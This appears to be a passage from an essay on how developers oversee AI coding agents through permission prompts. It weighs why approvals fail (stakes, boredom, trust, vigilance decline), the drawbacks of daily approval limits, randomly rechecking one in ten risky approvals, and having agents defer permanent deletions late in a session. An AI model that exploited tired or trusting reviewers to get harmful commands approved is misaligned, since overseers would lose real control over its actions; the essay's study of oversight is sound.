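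Long hours explain little of the failure seen in experiments so far, however. Anthropic's testers approved most dangerous commands even early in a session, and Yan's participants approved many unrequested actions in sittings of only a few minutes. Shorter working days and regular breaks would not have prevented those approvals. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), users also described adjusting their oversight to the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI, so a rested developer who finds cleanup jobs boring and trusts the agent will still check very little.

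Limiting approvals without reducing the work would create the same problem as in ROSTERS. At Anthropic's average of about ten actions per instruction, a limit of 100 approvals a day would allow about ten instructions if every action needed approval. Developers who reached the limit would either stop work or turn on auto-approve, and many would choose auto-approve. A laboratory can hire another screener, because any trained person can read a slide, but a second developer may not know whether `../shared/` is still in use, and the decision depends on that.

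A more useful idea in the laboratory slide rules is the routine recheck of work that one person has passed. A team could recheck one in ten approvals of risky commands. If a developer had wrongly approved five harmful commands, this would have a 41% chance of catching at least one. The recheck would come too late to prevent most of the damage, but the team would learn how often its reviewers miss things and could set personal limits, as laboratories do. The number of agents one person supervises at a time is comparable to the number of patients per doctor, and a team could limit it more easily than it could count decisions.

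Breaks may become more valuable as people stop answering prompts. A permission prompt draws the developer's attention, whereas people in Mackworth's test had to keep watching a pointer in case something happened. Developers who auto-approve and watch the output scroll past are doing something much closer to Mackworth's task. They would probably start to miss things within half an hour, if they hadn't already switched to another window.

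A work-hour rule for AI agents could be narrower than the one for pilots. The software can track the time and the length of a session, but not when the user last slept. After midnight, or many hours into a session, the agent could continue work that is easy to undo and postpone permanent deletions until morning.
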